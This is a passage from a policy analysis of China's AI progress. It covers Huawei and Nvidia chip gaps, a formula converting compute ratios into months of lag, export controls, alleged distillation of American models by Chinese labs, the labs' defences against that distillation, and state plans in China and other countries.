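| Chips in one fast network | Up to 8,192 | 72 |

Rubin calculates at least 17.5 times as fast and moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. Huawei tries to compensate by linking far more chips, and this is where it competes best. But distant chips in its network share connections with many others, so performance depends on arranging the work so that most data moves between nearby chips. Nvidia's 72 linked chips can all exchange data at full speed at once.

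Software is a further handicap. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. There have been signs of progress since then, including a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible.

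### When Chinese chip-making might catch up

In July 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimated that Nvidia's leading chip was only three times as fast as Huawei's, and treated weak software as a major obstacle. The outlook for China's hardware has since worsened. Epoch AI's September 2026 report estimated that Nvidia's lead was about seven times and expected it to reach 17.5 times by 2027. The later comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic, which probably favours Nvidia's newest chips, so the gap may have widened less than it appears.

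The report projects that Huawei will remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Nvidia's B200 arrived in late 2024, and Huawei's first chip with roughly the same speed is due in late 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028. In the long term, Huawei plans to stack processors on top of each other to fit in more transistors without printing finer circuits. Its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack chips with much finer circuits.

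Others doubt that the American lead can last. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence, current or historical, that a performance gap created by export controls persists for long. But it also puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects a fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography and American companies run short of electricity. Forecasters disagree mainly about the 2030s, and none of these forecasts has China matching American chip production this decade.

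### From a compute ratio to a lag

A developer's effective compute is the number of calculations it can afford multiplied by how much its methods get out of each one. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. The follower uses the same methods but has only one chip for every *R* that the leader has. The follower is then where the leader was *T* years ago:

g^T = R, so T = log(R) / log(g)

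If effective compute grew fourfold a year, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would be two years behind, because 4 × 4 = 16.

Actual growth is faster, since developers buy more chips and improve their methods. As an illustration, if chips grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The lag for a ratio of 16 is then log(16) / log(15) = 1.02 years, or about 12 months. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers estimate a similar lag of 13 months based on computing power alone.

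Both growth rates are uncertain. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Estimates of efficiency gains vary much more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability has fallen. One way of averaging the data gave a 60-fold improvement a year and another gave 16-fold, and the author expects about 20-fold. The table gives the predicted lag in months.

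| Yearly growth of effective compute (chips × efficiency) | Ratio of 7 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 16 | Ratio of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times (3 × 3) | 11 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 times (4 × 3) | 9 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| 15 times (5 × 3) | 9 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 80 times (4 × 20) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The lowest row warrants caution because some of the models behind MIRI's estimate probably learned from stronger models' outputs. The estimated efficiency rate may therefore include help that a lag based on compute alone should exclude.

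The formula also assumes that both sides know the same methods. If Chinese developers learned of each improvement six months late, they would lose half a year of efficiency gains, which would add about two and a half months to the lag at 15-fold growth. Comparing national totals can also give the wrong lag, because no developer controls all of its country's chips. The AI Futures Project cites this as one reason it expects China to be only three to six months behind with a fifth of the compute. The formula predicts about seven months for that ratio at 15-fold growth.

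### Whether export controls have failed

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among those who concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that the chip export controls had failed. Nvidia wants to sell to China, but the argument is worth answering because Chinese models are still only months behind the frontier.

The formula explains part of this, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Halving China's chips adds only about three months at 15-fold growth, and cutting them to a quarter adds about six. Controls can therefore deprive a country of most of its computing power and still leave it with good models. They do more to limit how many copies of a model the country can run, since that number falls in proportion to its chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. It also blames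 slow enforcement, which let chips suited to running models reach China for months after officials had been warned.

The observed lag also reflects American help that the controls didn't stop. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close behind because of loopholes in the controls and distillation. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in stricter rules, but CNAS (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the same methods of getting around what it calls a large and growing deficit in computing power. Kyle Chan told a U.S. House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. The controls may also have helped Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia and whose demanding work exposes faults in Huawei's software.

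The compute ratio determines how much of the difference between the predicted and observed lags is left for distillation to explain. A ratio of 16 predicts a lag of 12 months, four to seven more than the lag observed in mid-2026. But if smuggled and rented chips bring the true ratio down to 7, the predicted lag falls to less than nine months, which is less than two months above Epoch AI's average of seven for 2023 to 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, has equated distillation with having four times as many chips. At 15-fold annual growth, that is worth six months, which would account for the difference if the ratio is 16 but would exceed it if the ratio is 7.

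## How much of China's progress is independent

Chinese models are closer in capability to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. A developer with fewer chips can narrow the gap by inventing better methods, reproducing methods that others invented, or distilling a stronger model. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether each of these helps a developer short of chips more than one with plenty. If both gain equally, a developer with a tenth of the compute still has a tenfold disadvantage.

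### Inventing better methods

The best-known Chinese AI inventions come from DeepSeek. While a language model works, it keeps a record of the text so far, which can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses this record, so the same chip can serve more users. The company also reduced the computation needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. This usually requires a second network to estimate how well the model was expected to do. DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimisation, instead has the model try each problem many times and compares every attempt with the group's average.

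China leads the world in this kind of efficiency research, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Scarcity may encourage this research. Ho points out that a company planning an enormous training run has more to lose from an untested method, so the leading companies may stick to methods they know.

But testing new methods also takes chips, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested published advances on small models and found that some helped even at that scale, while others helped only as compute increased. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models. He sees no reason to expect companies with fewer chips to innovate faster. And when DeepSeek publishes an invention, American companies can use it too.

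China has researchers capable of inventing things. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there, and more of them now stay to work, according to 80,000 Hours. Stanford's AI Index found that the movement of AI talent to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017 (The Next Web, 2026). American companies still pay far more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high.

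Talented researchers are necessary for keeping up, but they don't explain why the lag is shorter than the compute ratio predicts. They would explain it only if Chinese researchers were better than American ones, or at least better at saving compute, and there is little evidence that they are.

### Reproducing other developers' methods

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

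*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared R1 with o1-preview on benchmarks from that period. R1 was 12 points behind at first, but a revised version caught up in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. In the next generation of models, which do longer tasks such as programming, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. The paper concludes that catching up takes half as long in each generation. The evidence for this trend is limited, because it comes from a handful of models and the researchers chose the benchmarks and decided where each generation began. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

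We also can't tell reproduction from distillation in these cases, since a company can do both at once. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clearer example of reproduction. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design but built a similar program within seven months. The team's program scored about 80 per cent on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Knowing that something works, and roughly how, can evidently save a lot of research.

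Leading developers also copy each other and learn from Chinese papers. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy everything they needed. Copying keeps Chinese developers from falling further behind, but it probably doesn't offset much of their chip shortage.

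### How much distillation helps

Distillation favours the follower much more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that distils their models gets some of the resulting skills without repeating the trial and error.

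DeepSeek measured the effect by training smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, on 800,000 examples produced by its own R1 model. The examples totaled about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI lists the scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, MATH, an easier set of problems, and GPQA, a science test. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

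| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model scored within three points of R1 on MATH but nine points below it on GPQA. Ho estimates that distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 100 or more for MATH, but only several-fold for GPQA. He thinks the average saving across many skills is probably several-fold and less than tenfold.

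The Institute for Progress has converted such evidence into months, using a method that ChinaTalk describes. It starts from the 16-to-1 ratio, which here compares the top American laboratories with the top Chinese ones and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this ratio alone should put China about 13 months behind. It then uses results such as DeepSeek's to estimate that distillation closes about six and a half months of that gap, or half.

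This agrees with the comparison to having four times as many chips, which would reduce a ratio of 16 to 4 and so halve its logarithm:

log(4) / log(16) = 1/2

A predicted lag of 12 months therefore falls to six. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the saving is about six months whatever the ratio, so it is half the lag only when the ratio is 16. With a ratio of 25, the lag would fall from 14 months to eight.

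A fourfold benefit is consistent with the five to eight months observed in mid-2026 if the true ratio is between about 12 and 24. The institute's estimate of 16 is within that range and already includes rented chips, so they aren't a reason to lower it. The estimate of the benefit is less certain. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of R1's reasoning, whereas outsiders usually see less of an American model's reasoning. The tests also covered mathematics and science, where distillation may work unusually well.

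Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gave Hindustan Times a similar estimate. He said the gap could almost double without distillation, though he started from a gap of three to six months.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because developers there repeatedly distil a new American model and then release their own. But the compute formula also predicts a steady lag if the ratio of chips and the rate of progress stay constant, so the pattern fits both explanations.

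### The allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of them, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns that month.

The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million of these to Alibaba, which had collected them over three months and concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks. That month, the FBI and two other American agencies accused six China-based companies of distillation attacks on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale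 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Beijing denies the accusations. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in its architecture, but it could also have trained the model on Claude's answers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) notes that Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for chip export controls. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author visited the three companies accused in February, complains that many Americans now say "China" distils, when the evidence concerned only three of the country's many laboratories.

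The message counts come from the accusers' own records, which outsiders can't check, though three government agencies have made the same general charge. There is separate evidence that Chinese researchers distil leading models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how it's done, with particular attention to step-by-step reasoning. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. That is weaker evidence, because a developer could have trained on text from those models that was already all over the internet, without querying them directly.

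Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges went into training or how much they helped. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, calls the likely impact of the February campaigns "very mixed" in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). He points out that developers often use another company's model just to clean up data they already have.

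The quantities were large enough to matter. Lambert suggests an exchange might contain 10,000 tokens. In that case, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used for its distilled models, and Alibaba would have collected 1.5 trillion. He thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

The most telling evidence comes from ByteDance. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that they could no longer distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the decision had set the company back.

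### The limits of distillation

According to a Chinese news site's paraphrase, Zhang gave staff a strategic reason for the ban: distillation could keep closing the gap with Claude but would make it hard to overtake. A model trained to imitate another has no examples of anything the other model can't do. To surpass that model, a developer needs its own reinforcement learning, which requires practice tasks, automatic checks on the answers and a lot of computing power.

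*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside Zyphra, a developer that uses distillation, argues that distilled data now serves mostly to give a model basic competence at a task. It argues that the big gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. If so, Chinese developers already do the most important part of the work themselves.

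The essay *The sample efficiency black hole* suggests the opposite. It argues that AI has improved mainly because companies have produced more and better training data, and that reinforcement learning is a way of producing data because it finds the attempts that worked. Customers can collect such data from a model's answers, but not the engineering behind them. On this view, followers catch up quickly because the leaders' most valuable asset, their training data, is also the easiest to copy.

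The two essays disagree mainly about how much of what a model learns from reinforcement learning shows up in its answers. DeepSeek's experiment suggests that a great deal does in mathematics. It provides much less evidence about tasks that take hours and require a model to recover from its own mistakes. American companies are making fast progress on these tasks, and Chinese companies appear to be collecting data on them.

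The size of the student model also matters. In DeepSeek's experiment, the smallest distilled model scored less than half as high on AIME as the largest. Ho would be surprised if a model distilled to a hundredth of its teacher's size kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and competes with these models, told Semafor that the shortcut often leads to a dead end (*Mustafa Suleyman's case against open-source AI shortcuts*).

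Distillation also depends on access to the stronger model. If an American company keeps its best model to itself for six months, Chinese developers have to distill an older one, which makes stealing the new model more attractive.

### What tighter access has done so far

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. They hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts cost money. Anthropic says these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and expects them to cost it perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now do so in under 1 per cent.

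Even if Anthropic's figure is right, many messages could remain. A 90 per cent cut to the 180 million messages collected over five months would leave 18 million, slightly more than the total Anthropic called an industrial-scale attack in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million, or 18 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption, which is still over four times what DeepSeek used. Hiding the model's reasoning may therefore matter more than reducing the number of messages. Hiding the reasoning protects coding ability least, because a customer who asks for a program has to receive the program.

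The new defences have had no visible effect on Chinese releases yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind the American leaders in late November, but Moonshot had probably collected much of its training data before access tightened. Zhipu's next flagship is delayed, but the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect at almost the same time as the defences, and either may have contributed. It will be hard to tell the two causes apart even when the next models arrive. If the Institute for Progress is right and the defences hold, the lag should grow by up to six months, though gradually, because Chinese developers keep the data and models they already have.

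Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its defences. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost of distillation or lower the quality of the results.

*Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) explains that the law only partly protects AI companies against large-scale extraction of their models' outputs. American copyright doesn't cover text that a machine wrote, and answers that a company sells to the public are hardly trade secrets. One appeals court has found that collecting data from a public website on a huge scale can be improper even if each item is free to view, but nobody knows whether judges would apply that to AI models. The most direct claim is breach of contract, because the big AI companies forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, but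 the contract doesn't bind someone who obtains the outputs second-hand. Tiwari wants Congress to pass a narrow law against large-scale extraction. The White House issued a memorandum on the problem on 23 April, and members of Congress have proposed a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### How quickly the cost of catching up falls

Without distillation, China's progress would depend on how many chips it had and how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model fell. To estimate the rate of that fall, MIRI took models released from 2023 to 2025 and found, for each level of capability, those that had reached it with the least training compute. The trend among these models shows how fast the compute needed for that level is falling. MIRI's 60-fold figure is a weighted average of the trends across levels, and is equivalent to the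 compute needed halving every two months. Its 16-fold figure is the median of the trends.

Other estimates are much lower. Epoch AI's best-known study, of models from 2012 to 2023, found gains of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two more: a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold from a study of open models. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI's study covered pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, while MIRI's figures include gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

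Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks MIRI's figures are too high. He argues that developers have increasingly tuned models to benchmarks and that test questions have leaked into training data, so newer models look more efficient than they are. But he thinks threefold is too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the rate at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that changing some assumptions could alter an estimate by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement. That would make the trend harder to interpret for China, because distillation is a cheap way to get better data.

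The choice of estimate matters a great deal. Suppose a Chinese developer can use a tenth of the compute that an American company used for a model. The table shows how many months the developer would need to match that model, first with a fixed supply of chips and then with a supply that triples every year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips fixed | Chips triple each year |
|---|---|---|
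| 3-fold (Epoch AI's earlier study) | 25 months | 13 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 10 months | 7 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI's forecast) | 9 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 7 months | 5 months |

MIRI is very unsure of its forecast. Its 80 per cent interval runs from twofold to 200-fold, which corresponds to 40 months down to five months in the fixed-chips column.

The threefold rate probably understates the speed of unaided catch-up because it leaves out the later stages of training. The MIRI figures probably overstate it because some of the efficient models behind them were distilled from stronger ones. A developer whose chips triple every year would therefore probably need about seven to 13 months to catch up without distillation, or 10 to 25 months if export controls stopped its chip supply from growing.

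## What governments add, in China and elsewhere

The estimates of how fast a Chinese developer could catch up without distillation assume that it has only the chips one company can get. A government could shorten that time by giving one developer the chips of many companies, or lengthen it by keeping foreign chips out. So far Beijing has kept many foreign chips out and left the domestic supply spread among competing firms.

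### Private companies inside a state system

China has no single state project to build a frontier model. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and their rivals make their own decisions about what to train, and compete for customers, staff and chips. The state sets plans and purchasing rules, provides loans, investment funds and public laboratories, and occasionally gives the companies instructions. More companies keep entering the field. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, compares the latest entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash each building a language model from scratch.

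The government mostly steers these companies by making some choices cheaper than others. Charles Sun of Yale gives examples in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage in public purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly halved the electricity costs of some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon because it could hardly win large public contracts otherwise.

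### What the plans contain

In March 2026, China's National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in its predecessor.

Most of the text on AI in China's 15th Five-Year Plan is about using it. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data includes a clause about "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", and a list of brain-science projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The plan gives no date or budget for either. Its most forceful wording is about supply chains, where it promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. It promises only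 feasibility studies for very large computing clusters.

The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council (2025) launched the previous August, focuses even more on using AI. It covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and international cooperation, and aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A short passage supports research into new model designs and more efficient training, but sets no target for model capability.

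### Money and computing power

State-guided investment funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. American private investors put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone. The Chinese government and state banks also promised hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, though much of this may go to factories and robots. The main state chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its third phase in 2024. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI and its infrastructure in three years, according to Inc. Russia.

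More money would not quickly solve the chip shortage. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina collection that advanced chip-making is now an engineering problem, and that the state can do little more to speed it up. She thinks the state can do more to reduce waste. Local governments have built data centres without checking whether anyone needed them, and state-owned companies often run their own small installations instead of renting from large cloud providers. Under the plan, a national network would send work to underused data centres.

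Local governments also provide computing power directly. One technology park outside Beijing gives its tenants free computing worth tens of millions of dollars. Beijing's city government aimed to add 50,000 petaflops in the second half of 2026, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI* (Deng, 2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and an H100 chip performs one or two petaflops, depending on the precision. The planned addition therefore equals 25,000 to 50,000 H100s, or 2 to 4 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

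### Telling firms to wait for the H200

Beijing told companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200, which is the clearest case of the state overriding what companies wanted. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), the import limits are meant to prioritize the domestic chip industry. They could mean a large loss of computing power.

Beijing's decision not to let its companies buy all the chips Washington allowed suggests that it will accept slower progress on models now in return for less dependence later. If it wanted a frontier model as soon as possible, it would probably have let them buy everything. It may still want one eventually. Relying on chips that Washington can cut off at any time would be risky for a long programme, and Chinese chip-makers need customers to improve.

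### Restricting foreign access to Chinese models

In the early summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The talks covered unreleased models. Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* adds that officials considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who can invest in AI start-ups. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China.

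A formal proposal then came on 16 October that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, including the weights and source code of some large models. Its thresholds include two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top 10, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, gives a further threshold of 10^26 calculations. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion, both exceed the parameter threshold.

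The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, and it would exempt technology already in the public domain. The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source exports. But it required companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, without waiting for the public consultation to end on 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. An account affiliated with state television, cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by 22 October.

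The registrations suggest that Beijing doesn't intend to end open releases now. But if it keeps the licensing system, it could stop a particular release without passing a new law. Stopping a release would affect every country that relies on downloading Chinese models, although Beijing could not recall the weights people already have.

### Is Beijing aiming at general AI?

Analysts disagree about how much Beijing wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The dispute is partly about translation, because the term in the Five-Year Plan, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In the DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan, who writes on Chinese technology, prefers the second meaning. She also notes that the government's 2026 work report omits the term, and concludes that officials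 see AGI as a worthwhile but not urgent long-term goal. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan mentions general-purpose large models separately, so the term probably refers to something more ambitious.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the strongest claim about Beijing's ambition. It argues that Beijing pursues frontier breakthroughs and widespread use of AI together because each supports the other, and that state institutions, elite laboratories and companies are coordinating their work. There is some evidence of interest among China's top leaders. The Politburo discussed AGI in April 2023, and two years later Zheng Nanning, a professor who works on AI that acts in the physical world, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping.

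Evidence of spending on that scale is harder to find. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* is a debate between two imagined analysts, a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic says the industry ministry put AGI in the same funding round as the metaverse, and that the projects called for data centres with just 1,024 chips. The believer answers that Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced their own AGI initiatives.

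Most of the other analysts think industrial use comes first. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI misleading. Brookings describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. It names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about AGI.

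Qian takes a middle position, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Qian attributes the ambition to build AGI to scientists and companies, who describe their work in the language of AI Plus to win official support. Many of them expect general intelligence to come from robots learning in the physical world, which would take longer than the automated software research that American companies are betting on. But they also do much of the same work as American companies, though they don't call it AGI. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai claimed that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days.

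The texts, the small AGI projects and the H200 decision all fit the industrial reading better. This is limited evidence about timing, because companies set the pace of China's frontier models and have commercial reasons to hurry. Beijing's intentions would matter much more if it took over the effort and pooled the country's chips.

### What pooling the chips would gain

At the end of 2025 a national project could have drawn on at most about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, counting smuggled chips. What it would gain depends on how many of these one company can already use:

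increase in the largest training run = share of the country's chips the project could use / share the best-supplied company can use now

If the company with the most chips can put a fifth of the country's total into one training run, and the project could use all of them, the project's largest run could be five times as big. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a fivefold increase equals log(5) / log(15) = 0.59 years of growth, or about seven months. The shares in the table are assumptions because Chinese companies disclose little about their chips.

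| Share that the best-supplied company can use now | Project uses all chips | Project uses half |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 3 times (5 months) | 1.5 times (2 months) |
| A fifth | 5 times (7 months) | 2.5 times (4 months) |
| A tenth | 10 times (10 months) | 5 times (7 months) |

Pooling even half the chips would be difficult. They are spread across many cities and come from Nvidia, Huawei and several smaller makers, each with its own software. Many already run models for customers. Half of them would be about 950,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 alone holds. Pooling would also help only once, and after that the lag would again depend on how fast each country added chips and improved its methods.

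Pooling chips would also have drawbacks. Companies that gave up their chips would lose customers and the revenue that pays for the next model. The country would also try fewer approaches. DeepSeek, Zhipu, ByteDance and Tencent currently disagree about which research matters most, and a national project would have to choose between their approaches before anyone knew which was right. A bad choice could easily erase the few months gained by pooling.

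China can get some of the benefit by building larger clusters without merging its companies. The industry ministry has called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more chips, and the chip-maker Moore Threads plans one of 100,000 with JD Cloud, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*. Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 chip is designed to work in clusters of up to 500,000. Building one that large would take almost as many chips as Alibaba's chip division has shipped across the Zhenwu family (560,000).

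### Other countries

Only about 18 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up outside the United States and China, and American companies own some of that share while Chinese companies rent some of it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race".

In June 2026, Axios' *Global AI wars* claimed, citing unnamed officials, that China and Japan had come closer to the most capable American models faster than intelligence agencies expected. Its only Japanese example, Fugu Ultra from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is an orchestrator, a program that passes each task to whichever of several existing models suits it best. Sakana claims that Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos this way, using American companies' models as interchangeable parts.

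If Sakana's claim is right, combining models can add substantial capability, and cutting off one supplier won't necessarily stop a foreign user. But that would not show that Japan can train a frontier model. If every American supplier withdrew, Fugu Ultra would be left with open-weight models, and the best of those are mostly Chinese. The claim about Japan is therefore weak evidence of an independent Japanese programme.

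European plans also depend on American chips. Mistral, the leading French developer, announced a data centre near Paris in 2025 with 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to perhaps 45,000 H100s, or about 4 per cent of Colossus 2. The same year, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Domyn, an Italian company that built its supercomputer with Nvidia, describes its Europa project as a frontier open-source model for all 24 official EU languages.

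South Korea has larger plans. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and four of the country's business groups. Each chip has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so together they would equal roughly 650,000 H100s, about half of Colossus 2, but divided among five owners. South Korea also makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which gives it more bargaining power than other buyers. India's national programme is much smaller, with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years and some 38,000 chips by late 2025.

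The Gulf states have money and energy but need Washington's permission to buy advanced American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Their models from that year were also far from the frontier. K2 Think, from G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi, was built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Humain's Arabic model, ALLaM, had 34 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

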